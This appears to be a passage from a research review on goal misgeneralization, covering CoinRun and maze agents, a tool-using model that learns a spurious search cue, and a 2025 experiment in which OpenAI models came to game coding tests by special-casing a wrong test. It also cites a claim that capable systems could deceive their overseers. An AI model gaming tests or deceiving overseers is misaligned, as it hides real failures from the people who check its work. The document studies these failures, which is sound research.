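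None of these experiments bears on the stricter definitions, which require an internal search, planning, or an agent rather than a device. Marks and colleagues examined a model's internals, but they found and removed features that detect gendered language. A classifier uses such features as evidence when it picks a label. A goal in the stricter sense would have to rank the results of giving one label or the other, and they did not look for such a ranking.

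## How far evidence from classifiers carries over to agents

Unlike a classifier, an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects what happens next. Several teams have trained agents on simple, correct rewards and found that the agents followed a feature that had merely coincided with the reward during training. Only some of these findings have a counterpart in the classifier results.

### The coin at the end of the level

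In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They used 100,000 automatically generated levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

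On every training level, the coin was at the end, so reaching the end also meant reaching the coin. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still got through the levels but usually ran past the coin to the end. The same correct reward rule applied throughout.

The coin may still have had some influence on the agent. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident, and their agent reached the coin more often than that.

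The agent might have learned to head right, or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to head right.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate helps determine which moves training encourages. In a test on 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate typically peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept running. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same reward, although they shared their image-processing layers.

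The bird classifier has no such mismatch between actor and critic, because its loss comes directly from the label. In an actor-critic agent, the reward reaches the actor partly through a learned estimate, which is another possible source of error. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the actor could learn a wrong goal even if the critic's values were right. The result also makes it harder to say what the agent's goal is, since someone who looked inside the network and took the critic's values for the goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

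### How many exceptions are enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often, and randomizing more levels increased this further. This might suggest that agents are easier to correct than classifiers, since the bird classifier still relied on the background when 5% of its training images were exceptions.

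Later results don't support that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy required different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the games, one where the cheese is usually in the corner and one with keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The threshold therefore differs between games, and the 5% in Waterbirds falls within the range.

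These agents also trained on newly generated levels throughout, so unlike the bird classifier they had no fixed set of exceptions to memorize. The maze results suggest that rare exceptions can fail to correct a system even then.

Langosco and colleagues built an earlier game with keys and chests, in which the agent's proxy was a means to the reward. The classifier cases lack this kind of proxy. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

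A key is a means to the reward, whereas the water behind a gull only happens to accompany the label. This difference affects how easily more varied training data can break the correlation. Designers can break the link between gulls and water by adding photographs of gulls on land. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of training tasks to remove many accidental correlations, but they point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. It would be much harder to find a varied set of useful tasks in which resources don't help.

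### Color, shape and chance

In CoinRun, the proxy was a direction of movement. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze test in which the agent had to choose between two visible features, color and shape. After training to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem).

This looks like a goal based on color, but the pattern was less consistent in a follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). In the original test, shrinking the picture to the size that the agent receives made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed this, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the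 training levels. Most of the agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

The likely explanation is how computers store color. Each picture has red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is bright in red and green but absent from blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training favors neither. An agent that relies on green would easily find a green line but could miss a red one.

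To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with a black background. When they had to choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly. An agent's choice in that test helped predict whether it would choose a yellow gem over a red line, but it accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, so the channel is only part of the explanation.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly favored a white gem over a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Its training had differed from the others' only in the random seed.

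Much of this is the same failure seen in classifiers, occurring inside an agent. The agent has to recognize its target to reach it, and several ways of recognizing it fit the training mazes equally well. The agent then navigates skillfully to whatever it has picked out. An observer would say it has a goal of reaching yellow things, but that goal may be little more than a detector for brightness in one color channel.

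Agents can also show a more consistent pattern than a single choice reveals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in succession, such as a red cross and then a black ring. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including some with colors and shapes that no agent had met in training. They then gave each object a score s for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

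$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The training objective did not require this consistency.

Shape generally mattered more than color for these agents, the reverse of the original maze result. The two experiments used different mazes and objects, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Given the follow-up on color channels, using a single seed is a real weakness, although the large number of related agents partly makes up for it.

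Brown and Young also found that earlier goals persisted after further training. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current target's features until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at zero, and colors and shapes are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and the cross shape a value of 1 each. If the next target is a red diamond, its value is already 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and the diamond shape. The agent now values the cross shape at 1 and the diamond shape at 0.5, even though its latest target was a diamond.

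The effect of training order resembles gradient starvation in classifiers, where a feature that already works slows the learning of another. The effect is real but seems modest, since a version of the model without any order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. The sum of feature values also resembles the bird classifier's sum of evidence from the bird and the background, but an agent has to act on that sum for many steps, in mazes it has never seen.

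### What planning adds

The planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, which can get better at reaching the wrong result as its predictions improve, uses two learned models:

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(r_t \mid s_t).$$

The transition model on the left predicts the next situation s from the previous one and the action a taken there, and the reward model on the right estimates the reward r in that situation.

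Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if the transition model gets any of them wrong. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, about 35% of plans work. If each is right 99% of the time, about 90% do. This improvement takes the agent to the coin far more often if the reward model is correct, but to the wrong place far more often if the reward model scores the end of the level instead.

A classifier can also do worse as its skills improve. If it relies on the background, getting better at detecting water will make it mislabel more conflict images. But each error is only one wrong label, and the classifier doesn't choose its images. An agent that gets better at prediction can reach places it couldn't reach before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively and systematically deceive the people overseeing them.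 The classifier experiments don't test for such behavior.

CoinRun does not demonstrate the argument about agents that plan, because its agent is a feedforward network with no separate transition model and may not plan at all. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far such networks plan implicitly. They cite some evidence that it can happen, including agents in a car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions despite being trained only on reward. The permeable wall is weak evidence against implicit planning in CoinRun, at least if the plan's goal was supposed to come from the critic's values. The planning argument is therefore a reason to expect goal misgeneralization to be more dangerous in more capable agents, but it has little bearing on how agents learn the wrong goal.

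### Feedback that fits two rules

People who cite the classifiers as an existence proof can accept all of this, because their claim is about what causes the failure. They argue that correct feedback can fit two different rules, and that training can then produce the unintended one. A bird classifier is enough to show this, even if its mistakes are harmless.

Langosco and colleagues explain their results similarly. In CoinRun and the mazes, the training levels did not determine which feature of a situation earned the reward, so which one the agent learned to pursue depended on inductive bias. They add that the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise the agent would fail through incompetence, like a network that had never learned to recognize birds.

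A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the shared problem for very capable agents. Let U be the intended objective and Ũ another one. Suppose that in every training situation σ, the two objectives have the same set of best policies:

$$\text{Best}(\tilde{U}, \sigma) = \text{Best}(U, \sigma) \quad \text{for every training situation } \sigma.$$

Suppose also that in some new situation, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U, the intended objective. An agent that always does the best it can for Ũ will also do what is best for U in training, so even perfect feedback gives no reason to reject it. In the new situation, it will do very badly by U, even if its model of the world is completely correct, because it has the wrong objective.

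The version of Waterbirds without conflict images has the same structure, with labels in place of policies. The two objectives, "name the bird" and "name the background", have the same best answer for every training picture. The lemma assumes, however, that training could produce any capable agent that does its best in the training situations. Real training methods have an inductive bias that makes some of these agents much more likely than others. The lemma establishes that such a failure is possible, and trained systems such as the bird classifier and the CoinRun agent show that it can happen in practice.

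Predictions about which rule a system will learn carry over less well, so evidence from classifiers trained on birds and backgrounds is a poor guide to the particular goal an agent will learn. Both kinds of system tend to learn features that their architecture makes easy to detect. But Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn proxies that give more frequent feedback than the real goal, as keys do compared with chests. A classifier gets a label for every picture, so this reason for favoring a shortcut doesn't apply to it. Results differ even among maze agents, with color dominating in one experiment and shape in another.

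### A tag that triggers a web search

Language models that use tools fall between the bird classifier and a planning agent. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant cue in the prompt could come to control which tool such a model uses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward if its final answer was right, whatever tools it had used.

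In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the math problems. The cue was a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, a tag with the word "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between markers. None of these indicates whether a question needs a search. After training, they tested the model on math problems with and without the cue. GSM8K, one of the two test sets, contains easier problems not used in training.

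| Cue | Math problems | Search rate, with / without cue | Accuracy, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
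| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |

Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in models trained without any cue. The larger increases must therefore come mainly from pairing the cue with the need for a search during training. The design is close to that of Waterbirds, where the background plays the role of the cue and the bird plays the role of the need for a search.

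A perfect correlation did not always produce a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues instead added code-like cues to the math problems, the model showed no clear tendency to run unnecessary Python on factual questions. They think this is because the model never got better at the math. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its math accuracy stayed between about 45% and 50%.

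When the cues were swapped, code-like cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned that task well. Search-like cues on the math problems had no clear effect. So a cue seems to become a shortcut only when the model is learning to use the tool well and the cue's meaning suits the tool. The evidence that competence matters is thin, because the model learned only one of the two tasks well and the tasks differ in other ways. The role of meaning fits the classifier evidence, where one planted sound became a shortcut and another did not.

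The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the answer-format cue, the effect remained when 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, but largely disappeared at 70%. This threshold is rough because each condition was a single training run on one model.

This study adds an example of a shortcut in a decision the model makes on the way to an answer. With the web-index tag, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39 points while accuracy fell by only 1.4, so checking only the final answers would hardly have revealed the shortcut. The small drop in accuracy also makes the study weaker evidence than CoinRun of a wrong goal under a correct reward. The original reward does not penalize an unnecessary search if the answer is right, so one could say that the designers never asked the model to avoid it. The model also still answered mostly correctly, and searching when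 the tag appears is closer to a reflex than to a goal.

Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The gap in search rates fell to at most 0.3 points, without an overall loss of accuracy. This penalty is a step toward feedback that rewards a model for acting for the right reasons, in addition to answering correctly.

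### Right answers with suspect reasoning

In a 2025 experiment with OpenAI models, researchers tried to produce test-gaming from training data that contained none. Each coding problem came with a few tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case. They kept only the responses in which it wrote an honest solution anyway, then trained the model on those responses without the instruction.

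The model gamed the tests more often after training. The rate also rose in GPT-4o, a larger model trained on the same responses, but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already gamed the tests often. All four models gamed the tests more often than they did when trained on honest responses with the instruction left in the prompt. The data set had fewer than 150 examples, and the main test covered only this kind of coding problem, so it is uncertain how general the effect is.

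The main objection is that the training responses included the model's written reasoning as well as its code. About half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training taught the models to reproduce this reasoning, so they may have learned to think about the tests and then acted on those thoughts. The researchers could have checked this by training on the code alone, but they did not.

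Unlike the failures of the bird classifier and CoinRun, the failure in this experiment appeared on new problems from the same source as the training problems, so it did not require the kind of distribution shift that goal misgeneralization involves. The experiment shows that checking every final answer can miss a problem elsewhere in the training data. It is weaker evidence about correct feedback than the bird pictures, because the models were given suspect reasoning to imitate, while the bird classifier received only pictures and labels.
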